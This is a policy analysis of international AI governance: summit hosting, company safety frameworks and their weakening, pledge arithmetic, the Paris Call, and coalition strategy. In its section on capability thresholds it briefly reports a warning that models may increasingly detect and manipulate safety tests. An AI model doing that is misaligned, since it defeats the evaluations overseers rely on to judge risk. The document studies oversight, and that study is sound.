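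The host may also settle for a text with a strength of 2 and collect all five signatures, since a long list of names looks like success. The New Delhi summit came close to doing this. A consensus rule makes a weak text likely but gives governments a reason to trade concessions for a stronger one. An optional declaration avoids deadlock but also removes the pressure on everyone to make concessions on the final night.

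Switzerland could recreate some of that pressure by announcing in advance that it will publish a particular statement only if every government in a named group endorses it. The group might be the governments of countries with the leading AI developers. Each would then know that its refusal would block the statement. But one of them might still refuse, and a host that has staked its reputation on a single document can end up where Turkey and Australia did in Antalya. Switzerland could try this more safely with a separate statement that the summit could do without.

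Using paired facilitators depends on having established blocs. In 2015 Fabius could put a Norwegian minister beside one from Saint Lucia, and everybody understood which two camps they came from. AI summits have no such blocs, and the split between rich and poor countries is not always the one that matters there. On the safety of advanced models, for example, a sensible pair might be one facilitator from a country with large AI developers and another from a country that only uses their products. Neither would have a group to report back to, so any compromise would commit only their two countries. Pairs may still be useful for running a working group or for making a session look fair.

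Two countries can also co-host the whole summit, as in Seoul and Paris. Velasco and colleagues say this lets hosts split the costs and brings in different points of view, but warn of deadlock if the hosts disagree. The divided presidency in Antalya is a recent example of a shared arrangement going badly.

The French decision to invite leaders on the first day requires a long conference with an unfinished text, but not a consensus rule or fixed parties. The leaders gave their instructions and left, and negotiators had twelve days to act on them. At Bletchley ministers met first and leaders second, which did no harm because the declaration was ready. In Geneva it would hardly matter which day leaders came. To get the same benefit as Paris, the Swiss would have to involve them well before June. An inexpensive way to do this, based on Seoul's video meeting, could be a short call in early spring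 at which heads of government tell their sherpas what to aim for.

Some governments have sent heads of state to AI summits, while others have sent lower-ranking officials. Velasco and colleagues say this can cause tension, and recommend that hosts make clear what level of attendance they expect, as the G20 does.

### The Oxford Martin proposals

Several of these obstacles would shrink if the series had regular members and its own staff. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed both in their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. In a July 2026 review, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had grown and had hosts named up to 2028, but still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat. They thought this limited its long-term influence and repeated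 four of their proposals.

| Proposal | How it would work | Drawback that the 2025 memo concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | A core group of governments and leading companies deals with advanced AI; a wider group discusses how AI can serve the public | The core group may look like an exclusive club |
| Durable secretariat | A small team stays on from one summit to the next, and each host adds its own staff | It needs continuing funds and coordination |
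| Coordinated agendas | Three successive hosts work from a plan covering several years; the core group sets the agenda for advanced AI and the host sets the rest | Large countries may dominate, and hosts lose some freedom |
| Technical meetings | Between summits, the core group reviews new science and progress on earlier promises | Countries outside the core group may feel second-class |

The two tracks are the most ambitious proposal. Membership of the first would depend on factors such as a country's AI capabilities, its experts and whether leading developers fall under its laws. The memo lists 16 possible members, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. With a fixed group of this size, a host could circulate drafts, appoint facilitators and hold private talks, much as France did. But Velasco and colleagues do not propose a voting rule for the group, and that rule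 would determine how much pressure members faced to compromise.

The list of members includes no African or Latin American country, although the memo wants hosting to rotate between regions and only core members to bid. Switzerland is also missing, so it could not have offered Geneva under these rules, even though the memo recommends neutral venues because they make it easier for rival powers to attend. A government can revise the list, but the countries left off would notice, and such divisions can last, as in the climate convention, which still divides rich countries from the rest much as it did in 1992.

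The memo also leaves the role of companies unsettled. It would add the leading AI laboratories to the first track, but elsewhere gives them only observer status. Two of its authors work for Google DeepMind, one of those laboratories, which is a reason to treat its case for a company seat with a little care. The memo says that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

Technical meetings have become more urgent since 2025, because summits are getting further apart while AI developers have sped up. The gap between summits was six months before Seoul, nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi, and it will be sixteen before Geneva. After the Paris AI summit, de Zoete called for summits every six months because companies were releasing new models every quarter, according to the newsletter of AIGI, the Oxford group behind the memo. Few heads of government would come twice a year, but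 experts and ministers might, and they could check whether earlier promises had been kept, which no host has had much reason to do.

### The case against more institution

Velasco and colleagues make much of the opposing case themselves. They argue that governments came to the early summits because nobody had to give up any authority, and that leaders gave their own time because they could shape the programme. A fixed agenda and formal membership might drive both governments and leaders away. The memo therefore treats the participants' political will as more important than any particular design. The climate talks support this view, since their treaty, calendar and professional secretariat did not prevent the problems at Copenhagen and Antalya.

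A permanent secretariat would also need a host organization. The OECD already supports other AI work, but China is not a member. Housing the secretariat in an organization that a major power distrusts would weaken the summit series more than having no secretariat does now. Membership rules could cause a worse dispute, which the AI summits have avoided only because they have no rules. The parties to the climate convention, for example, have never settled their dispute over its voting rule.

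Ó hÉigeartaigh has a different objection, to keeping everything in one series. After the Paris AI summit, he warned against steering the summits back towards the Bletchley agenda while also using them to promote investment and inclusion. He expected this to set the supporters of each cause against one another and dilute the results on all of them. He would rather leave the summits to their broader themes and have safety experts and officials from the leading AI countries work through separate channels. Two tracks would partly address his concern because the core group would have its own agenda, but its members would still share a venue, a host and a news cycle with everyone else. A separate channel, however, would lack the leaders whose presence makes companies and ministries pay attention.

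A small secretariat has the best ratio of benefit to risk. It would need no membership list or treaty, and a handful of people could preserve the records, contacts and promises that are now lost when the host changes. Switzerland and the Emirates could begin by agreeing to keep a few of Gianotti's staff on until the 2028 summit.

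## Can the pledge system work for AI safety?

AI companies already make safety pledges that resemble governments' climate pledges. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing the most severe risks of their models, and each could decide most of what went into its own policy. They agreed six months after the first AI summit, whereas governments argued about climate pledges for more than two decades before adopting them.

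### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, gave each company until the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how it chose them, how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough.

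The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Companies may also change their approach, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

In New Delhi in February 2026, companies made different pledges. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. They promised that by the next summit they would publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. They are expected to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing G7 scheme.

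Neither New Delhi pledge deals with severe risks. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Brakel complained that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, however, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

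The pledge on usage statistics at least has a deadline, the Geneva summit in June 2027. The pledge on languages would be easy to meet on paper. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could translate an English test of medical knowledge into Hindi and miss the questions Indian users ask about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries.

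### Who kept the Seoul promise

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, making 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 that have published a framework. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that do not fully meet the commitments. Ten of the original 16 signatories have published a framework. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

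About five in six governments have submitted their latest climate pledge, though many did so late. This evidence is rough, but it suggests that a legal duty to file a pledge does some good even without a penalty.

Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. A few days after the Paris AI summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. Two later studies examined the quality of the frameworks in more detail.

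*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

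The study graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the test report its framework had promised. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third in the study. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they commit to in writing. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers already had strong concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that let customers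 download and adapt their models.

| Study | What it graded | Highest | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published frameworks | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% | 18% | Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' policies and practices | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C | D- | Mistral F |

The studies disagree about some companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's reviewers put Meta well behind. But both find that companies seldom define their thresholds precisely. Every company scored below 25 per cent in the SaferAI study on stating how much risk it would accept. The Seoul text was meant to let outsiders tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they often cannot, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

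### Later versions that promise less

Governments are supposed to make each climate pledge stronger than the last, but several AI companies have weakened their safety commitments. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework that committed it to outside testing of its safeguards. The final version in August dropped this commitment and repeatedly replaced "would" with "may". Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI research, but the third version of its framework refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". That version also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that the release adds little to the risk competitors already create. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for these changes, although the Seoul commitments had called for companies to give reasons.

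Anthropic did give its reasons when it made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Its previous policy had implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable, and the new one drops that promise. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

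Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. An escape clause in a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. The company also had a reason not to announce that a model had reached a danger threshold, since doing so could have forced it to pause. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, and it has kept its existing protections. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not have kept.

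That defence of Anthropic is reasonable, but it weakens the case for pledges. The company with the highest marks in both studies decided it could not keep the most important promise from Seoul by itself. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported the option of a pause, but only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

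### Compared with the climate pledges

| Part of the system | Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement | AI companies' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Who pledges | Nearly all governments | 20 companies |
| Common measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None; each company defines its own thresholds |
| Reporting duty | Binding under the treaty | Voluntary under the Seoul text; partly binding in California and the EU |
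| Update cycle | Every five years | Whenever the company chooses |
| Upward ratchet | Each pledge should go beyond the last | None; a company may weaken its policy if it gives reasons |
| Collective review | Global stocktake by all parties | None by the summits; outside groups publish their own assessments |

Governments pledge on behalf of everyone who emits greenhouse gases in their territory and can pass laws to make them comply, whereas a company can pledge only for itself. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two important Chinese developers, had not signed the Seoul commitments by late 2025, so the pledges did not cover the risks from their models.

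Governments tried to fill one of the gaps in the table. In Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would have given the companies a common measure, but two years later the companies were still using their own thresholds.

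The AI companies' pledges do have the advantage of being much more detailed than climate pledges. A climate pledge may contain little more than a percentage and a date, but a good safety framework describes dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the people responsible for decisions. This detail helps a company organise its own work, but it also makes the pledges harder to add up, as a climate-style stocktake requires.

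### Ten developers and one refusal

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten avoid an accident that year is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 65 per cent.

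If all ten companies cut their individual risk to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one accident falls to about 10 per cent. If nine do so and one refuses, the chance is about 18 per cent, and the company that refused accounts for more than half of it.

For comparison, suppose the ten countries in the earlier climate example, each emitting 10 units, promise to cut their emissions to 1 unit each. If one refuses, total emissions fall from 100 to 19 instead of 10, so the refusal makes the total cut a tenth smaller than intended.

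| | Nobody acts | All ten act | Nine act, one refuses | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 100 units | 10 units | 19 units | 10% |
| Chance of an accident in one year | 65% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Chance of an accident in ten years | Almost 100% | 63% | 86% | 61% |

Over a single year the two problems are fairly similar, since the refusal reduces the benefit by 15 per cent for AI and 10 per cent for the climate. Over ten years they are very different. A country that keeps refusing still reduces the effect of climate action by only a tenth, but an AI developer that keeps refusing cancels most of what the other nine achieved, because it has a new chance of causing an accident every year and one accident is enough.

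This assumes that the world could not recover from a single accident. If it could, the number of accidents would matter more. There would be an average of one a year if nobody acted, 0.1 if everyone did and 0.19 if all but one did. One refusal then removes a tenth of the benefit, as it does with emissions. Self-chosen pledges therefore suit ordinary AI harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, better than the catastrophes that the Seoul commitments were meant to prevent.

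The independence assumption is also doubtful, because developers copy one another's methods and may share flaws. At the extreme, one shared flaw could cause accidents at all the careless companies at once. The chance of at least one accident would then be 10 per cent if no company acted, 1 per cent if every company did and 10 per cent if a single company refused. The starting risk is lower than it would be if accidents were independent, but one company's refusal adds more risk.

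AI developers, like countries, are not equally important to a pledge system. A small company with weak models could refuse to join without adding much danger, but a refusal by one of the three or four leading developers would matter a great deal. This makes the task a little easier, because a pledge system could provide most of its benefit if only the leading developers joined.

### Competition, measurement and speed

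The incentive to free ride is even stronger in AI than in climate policy, because a developer that refuses to slow down can also take customers, staff and investors from its cautious competitors. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause depends on this. The same argument applies between countries. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* says that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, and mentions American fears that regulation would give Chinese companies an advantage.

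However, AI developers have a selfish reason to prevent accidents, because a serious one would also hurt the company that caused it. Coal-burning countries mostly lack such a reason to cut emissions, since most of the harm falls elsewhere. After an AI accident, customers might leave, courts could award damages, and the government could shut down the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a new model, within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, since a company cannot lose more than everything it has.

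Measurement is a more basic problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. AI risk has no common unit. Tests can show that a model helps a biology student with a dangerous procedure, but nobody can convert the result into a probability of a pandemic. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied contain no scores for how likely or how severe the risks are. Without such scores, nobody can calculate an equivalent of the emissions gap that UNEP publishes every year.

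The five-year climate cycle would be far too slow for AI. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Even frequent revision does not ensure that a policy covers the right risks. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 version dropped its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. In the same half-year, the company's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, some for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to the model, so it evidently took the danger seriously, but its main safety policy had no specific cyber threshold.

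### Who could carry out a stocktake?

The nearest thing to an official review is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Independent experts presented an interim version in Seoul and a full one for the Paris AI summit, and they also publish shorter updates. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safety frameworks as a group. It counts at least 12 companies that have adopted or announced one, says many of the measures are voluntary, and finds that the frameworks often fail to link a model's abilities to real-world harm.

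The update also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, in which companies had done best at marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst at protecting their models from theft. One would expect roughly this from promises that nobody enforces, since watermarks are relatively cheap and visible to the public, while strong security is expensive and mostly invisible.

The report has some qualities of a good stocktake. It appears often enough for a fast-moving field, and it describes companies collectively, which governments tend to accept more readily than a ranking. But it is closer to the climate system's scientific panel than to its stocktake, because in it scientists describe the state of knowledge. A stocktake requires the parties themselves to agree that they are doing too little and to say what they will do next, and the AI summits have no step for this.

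A month before the Paris AI summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues made a better proposal in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. They wanted the summits to become the main forum for tracking the Seoul commitments, with companies reporting on their frameworks to everyone present. They thought securing the existing promises might matter more than collecting stronger ones. The retreats since then support their view, but France did not turn the summit into such a forum.

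After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, announced that it would track promises from all past and future summits. Its *Building Momentum* says people should be able to see what was agreed at each summit and "exactly where we stand on implementation". The non-profit also plans regular calls before Geneva to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

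Partnership on AI's planned tracker would fill a gap, since most existing trackers look only at the Seoul commitments or at the companies' frameworks. Partnership on AI will find it easier than the Future of Life Institute to get companies to cooperate, though it may be more reluctant to embarrass them. A Microsoft executive gave a keynote at its New Delhi event, and a Google DeepMind employee sat on the panel. To be useful, the tracker would need to publish its criteria in advance and list broken promises by company.

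Four groups already publish scores or lists showing which companies have kept the Seoul commitments, so another tracker will add little if companies can ignore it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and faced no consequences. Switzerland controls its own guest list, so it could reserve speaking slots for companies that have published a framework and answered a short set of standard questions about it. It could then give each company ten minutes to explain any promise it had missed or weakened.

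### Can the weaknesses be repaired?

Thresholds based on what a model can do might be the missing common measure. Governments could agree, for example, that certain protections must be in place once a model can help a person with basic scientific training get most of the way to building a biological weapon. Companies already use such thresholds, which do not require anyone to estimate a probability. But they are a much cruder measure than tonnes of emissions. Two companies can test for the same ability in different ways and get different results, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. A company that sets, tests and announces its own threshold also has a reason to find that its model has not reached it, so shared thresholds would need outside testers.

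Shorter cycles are easier to arrange. Anthropic reports every three to six months, which shows that a company can manage them, and Dennis and colleagues thought that summits every six to nine months might suit the pace of AI. Summits now come more than a year apart, so companies would have to file most reports between them. But frequent revision also makes it easier to weaken a policy. Governments could leave companies free to strengthen a framework at any time but ask them to give three months' public notice before weakening it. A company could still go ahead, but employees, customers and regulators would have time to object.

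A notice period makes it slightly harder to leave a pledge. The Paris Agreement's waiting period was a stronger barrier, but it only delayed the American departure. A company can now leave the Seoul commitments without announcing it. Governments could discourage this by buying AI only from companies with an up-to-date framework. That would most affect companies that want public contracts and have little effect on foreign developers that don't.

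Some companies now make their pledges conditional on what others do. Anthropic used to start from strict protections and reserved the right to relax them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to do more if competitors do the same. In theory this helps with free riding, because a refusal has consequences. But if all ten developers in the example wait for unanimous agreement, a single refusal leaves the yearly risk at 65 per cent. If the other nine had gone ahead anyway, it would have been 18 per cent. A pledge that takes effect once eight of the ten have joined would be safer, because the risk would fall to 25 per cent even with two refusals.

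The most promising way to fix the pledge system is to copy the legal design of the Paris Agreement, which makes the procedure binding and leaves the content to each party. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already does this by requiring large developers to publish a framework. It goes further than the Paris Agreement because a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework that meets set criteria.

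Fining companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for its legal obligations, and Stelling and colleagues judged its voluntary policy to be the more comprehensive of the two. The legal document may cover less for innocent reasons, but a sensible lawyer would advise a company to leave out any promise it isn't required to make. Regulators can limit such omissions by setting minimum contents, such as at least one threshold that an outsider could check. Each new requirement makes the system more like ordinary regulation, which may be appropriate for the most dangerous models.

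A legal duty to publish also does not stop companies from weakening their promises over time. Copying each other's safeguards could help. Anthropic has promised to try seriously to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better than its own and cost about the same. If every leading developer adopted that rule, an improvement at one would spread to the others without anyone having to agree on a measure of total risk. The SaferAI study suggests there is plenty to copy, especially in how companies organise their decisions about risk, where the median score is 20 per cent but a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 per cent. A host could ask companies to sign such a promise in Geneva. The promise would probably do less to spread expensive measures such as stronger security, since a company could always say that the costs were not comparable.

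## Could a coalition of willing states move AI summits forward?

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI joined a group of governments in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a new set of safety promises. Both companies had retreated from the promise to pause that they made in Seoul. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that about 50 people took part, including the heads of both companies. The meeting was not part of the AI summit series, and countries that disliked the text could not hold it up.

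### What the signatories promised

The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers testing, accountability and early warnings.

| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers support tests by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements |
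| Shutdown | Developers build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Incident alerts | Governments, companies and researchers share information about serious incidents | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Common standards | All signatories work on a shared framework for testing, and publish non-sensitive results in one format | No date |
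| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Concerns must be about systemic risks and rest on reasonable grounds |
| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" to clarify who answers for large-scale damage | No promise of a law |

The shutdown promise is the firmest. It covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because companies now use AI to build their next models, as Britain's AI Security Institute warned in a letter that the prime minister read to MPs (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The promise cannot cover copies that customers have downloaded. Developers only acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards from those copies.

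The testing promise is much looser. A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models could claim to comply without changing anything. Another passage commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so the promise is only as strict as each country's rules.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, which is fair because the text has no deadlines or penalties and names no one to check whether signatories keep their word. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. But a text with these provisions would probably have attracted fewer companies. In Seoul, the companies did promise to set limits, but several later loosened them.

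### Who signed, and who may have signed later

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, the non-profit of AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

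The Dutch government's list, published the next day, has nine governments. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The Canadian text lacks the word "verification" in a passage on urgent priorities, while the Dutch text and the French president's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), both include it. Governments seem to have been editing the document around the time they signed it, and Canada probably published an earlier version of both the list and the text.

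Whether Britain signed is still a little uncertain. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes what Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the meeting but does not mention that he signed anything. Press reports on 10 November still put the number of countries at six.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Neither list includes a Chinese developer. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, doubts how much the promises can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

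### The larger group in September

Seven weeks earlier, a larger group of governments had signed a shorter text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Norwegian prime minister is listed first among its 22 signatories, who come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

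The September text is bolder than the Paris Call. Its signatories ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems reach dangerous levels of ability. They were mostly making demands of others, however, since few of their countries have a leading AI developer. The Paris Call, which developers signed themselves, has "where appropriate" in place of "mandatory". Governments may well have given up that word to get the companies' signatures, although nobody has published an account of the drafting.

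Five of the first six governments to sign the Paris Call had already signed the September text; France was the only new one. If the Dutch list is right, 24 countries support at least one of the two texts, but fifteen of the September group, including Germany and Spain, did not sign the Paris Call. That is a poor result for a coalition that wants to grow, though some of the fifteen may not have had time to study a text that was still changing.

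### Compared with the High Ambition Coalition

In 2015 the High Ambition Coalition drew much of its influence from members who usually sat in opposing blocs. The first six signatories of the Paris Call are four European countries, Canada and Bahrain, which is a narrower group. The September group is closer to the 2015 model. But AI diplomacy has no settled blocs, so a mix of regions is less significant than it was in the climate talks.

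South Korea, India and Switzerland, three of the six countries that have hosted or will host an AI summit, are on neither list. Switzerland may have good reason to stay off both. France kept its distance from the European Union in 2015 to look impartial, and Switzerland could do the same, provided someone else in Geneva argues for strong language.

A coalition also benefits from members with an obvious moral claim, such as the Marshall Islands, which are threatened by rising seas. No country faces such a visible threat from AI, and the people who speak about the danger with most authority are scientists such as Bengio, who have no seat in an intergovernmental negotiation. Governments that AI has harmed might gain some standing. Burnham said that AI tools may have played a role in a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human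 Control of AI* (2026). But the investigation was not finished, and damage to a computer system moves people less than the threat of an island being lost to the sea.

Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone could speak for countries that will be affected by AI systems they did not help build. Their governments may care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. The September text is meant to serve both interests. It calls for oversight that does not widen the gap between countries, and for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. The 2015 coalition made a similar bargain, in which poor members supported strong climate goals and rich ones supported more money. The AI version does not specify a sum, so finance ministers in Sierra Leone and Kenya have little to evaluate.

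The 2015 coalition had also agreed on its wording before the conference. The Paris Call gives its signatories shared wording too, but some of it is too vague to be useful in a negotiation. "Timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" could mean within a day or a year. The British government's cybersecurity bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A limit like that would give delegates something specific to accept or refuse.

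Large powers also joined the 2015 coalition in the last days of the conference, first the United States and then Brazil. They had a reason to hurry because governments were about to adopt a treaty and wanted credit for it and a say in its wording. The Paris Call has no similar deadline, so the United States can join at any time or not at all. A late arrival could also weaken the group's demands, as the United States tried to do in 2015 over the temperature goal.

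Some of the large powers in AI are companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both joined the coalition on its first day, and their signatures probably matter more to the safety of frontier models than those of most governments. It is less clear whether they are free to keep their promises, because the US government has not joined the Paris Call and has already ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model once.

### The network of testing institutes

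The Paris Call names one existing body that could do some of the practical work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It links government institutes that test AI models. Ten members launched it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from the name.

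In their first joint exercise, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. Later rounds added more languages and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These exercises examine the tests more than the model, because a common danger threshold means little until laboratories measure it the same way.

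The network has an advantage over the Paris Call because it includes the United States and its work doesn't require ministers to agree on anything sensitive. But China was not a founding member, and the network cannot make a company hand over a model, so the institutes depend on open models, voluntary agreements and whatever powers their own governments have given them. The Paris Call signatories could help by giving the network models to test, which the text encourages but does not require.

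### What middle powers have proposed

Middle powers are countries with some wealth and expertise but no control over the most advanced AI. After the Paris AI summit of 2025, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet proposed in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that Britain and the European Union form an "AI risk management bloc". Britain had just refused to sign the summit's declaration, and the EU was writing a code of practice for the largest models. Campos and Touzet thought Britain and the EU could both present themselves as champions of safe AI, but admitted that the bloc could not solve international governance alone.

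If the summits could not be repaired, Campos and Touzet wanted a new forum modelled on early nuclear diplomacy. In 1955, during the Cold War, government scientists met in Geneva to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power. They write that this conference drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a lasting forum for nuclear governance. The comparison suits another Geneva meeting fairly well, but it has a weakness. Governments controlled nuclear technology and could decide what to share, whereas most of the useful knowledge about frontier AI is held by private companies that compete with one another.

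Other proposals are about bargaining power. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, called for more British technology companies, a national plan for AI chips and closer work with allies, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). The worry behind such plans became more urgent when the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI".

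### Britain and the G20

Britain wants to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and work towards a common set of global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). His office confirmed the plan after his November meeting with Macron. On 30 November, he called on governments to back the principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

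No other government has yet agreed to his proposal, the Manchester Compact. The Paris Call already contains a version of each of the compact's four parts.

| Manchester Compact | Nearest wording in the Paris Call |
|---|---|
| Humans can intervene when AI goes wrong | Shutdown mechanisms |
| Companies disclose risks and report incidents | Disclosure of known risks; shared incident alerts |
| Independent safety checks | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
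| Safeguards against misuse | A common framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

This overlap gives the coalition a live negotiation, which it otherwise lacks. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Governments that have signed the Paris Call could then support the draft from several regions at once, as coalition members supported one another in 2015. Their support would also help the hosts, because Britain could point to it to keep strong options in the text, much as the French presidency did.

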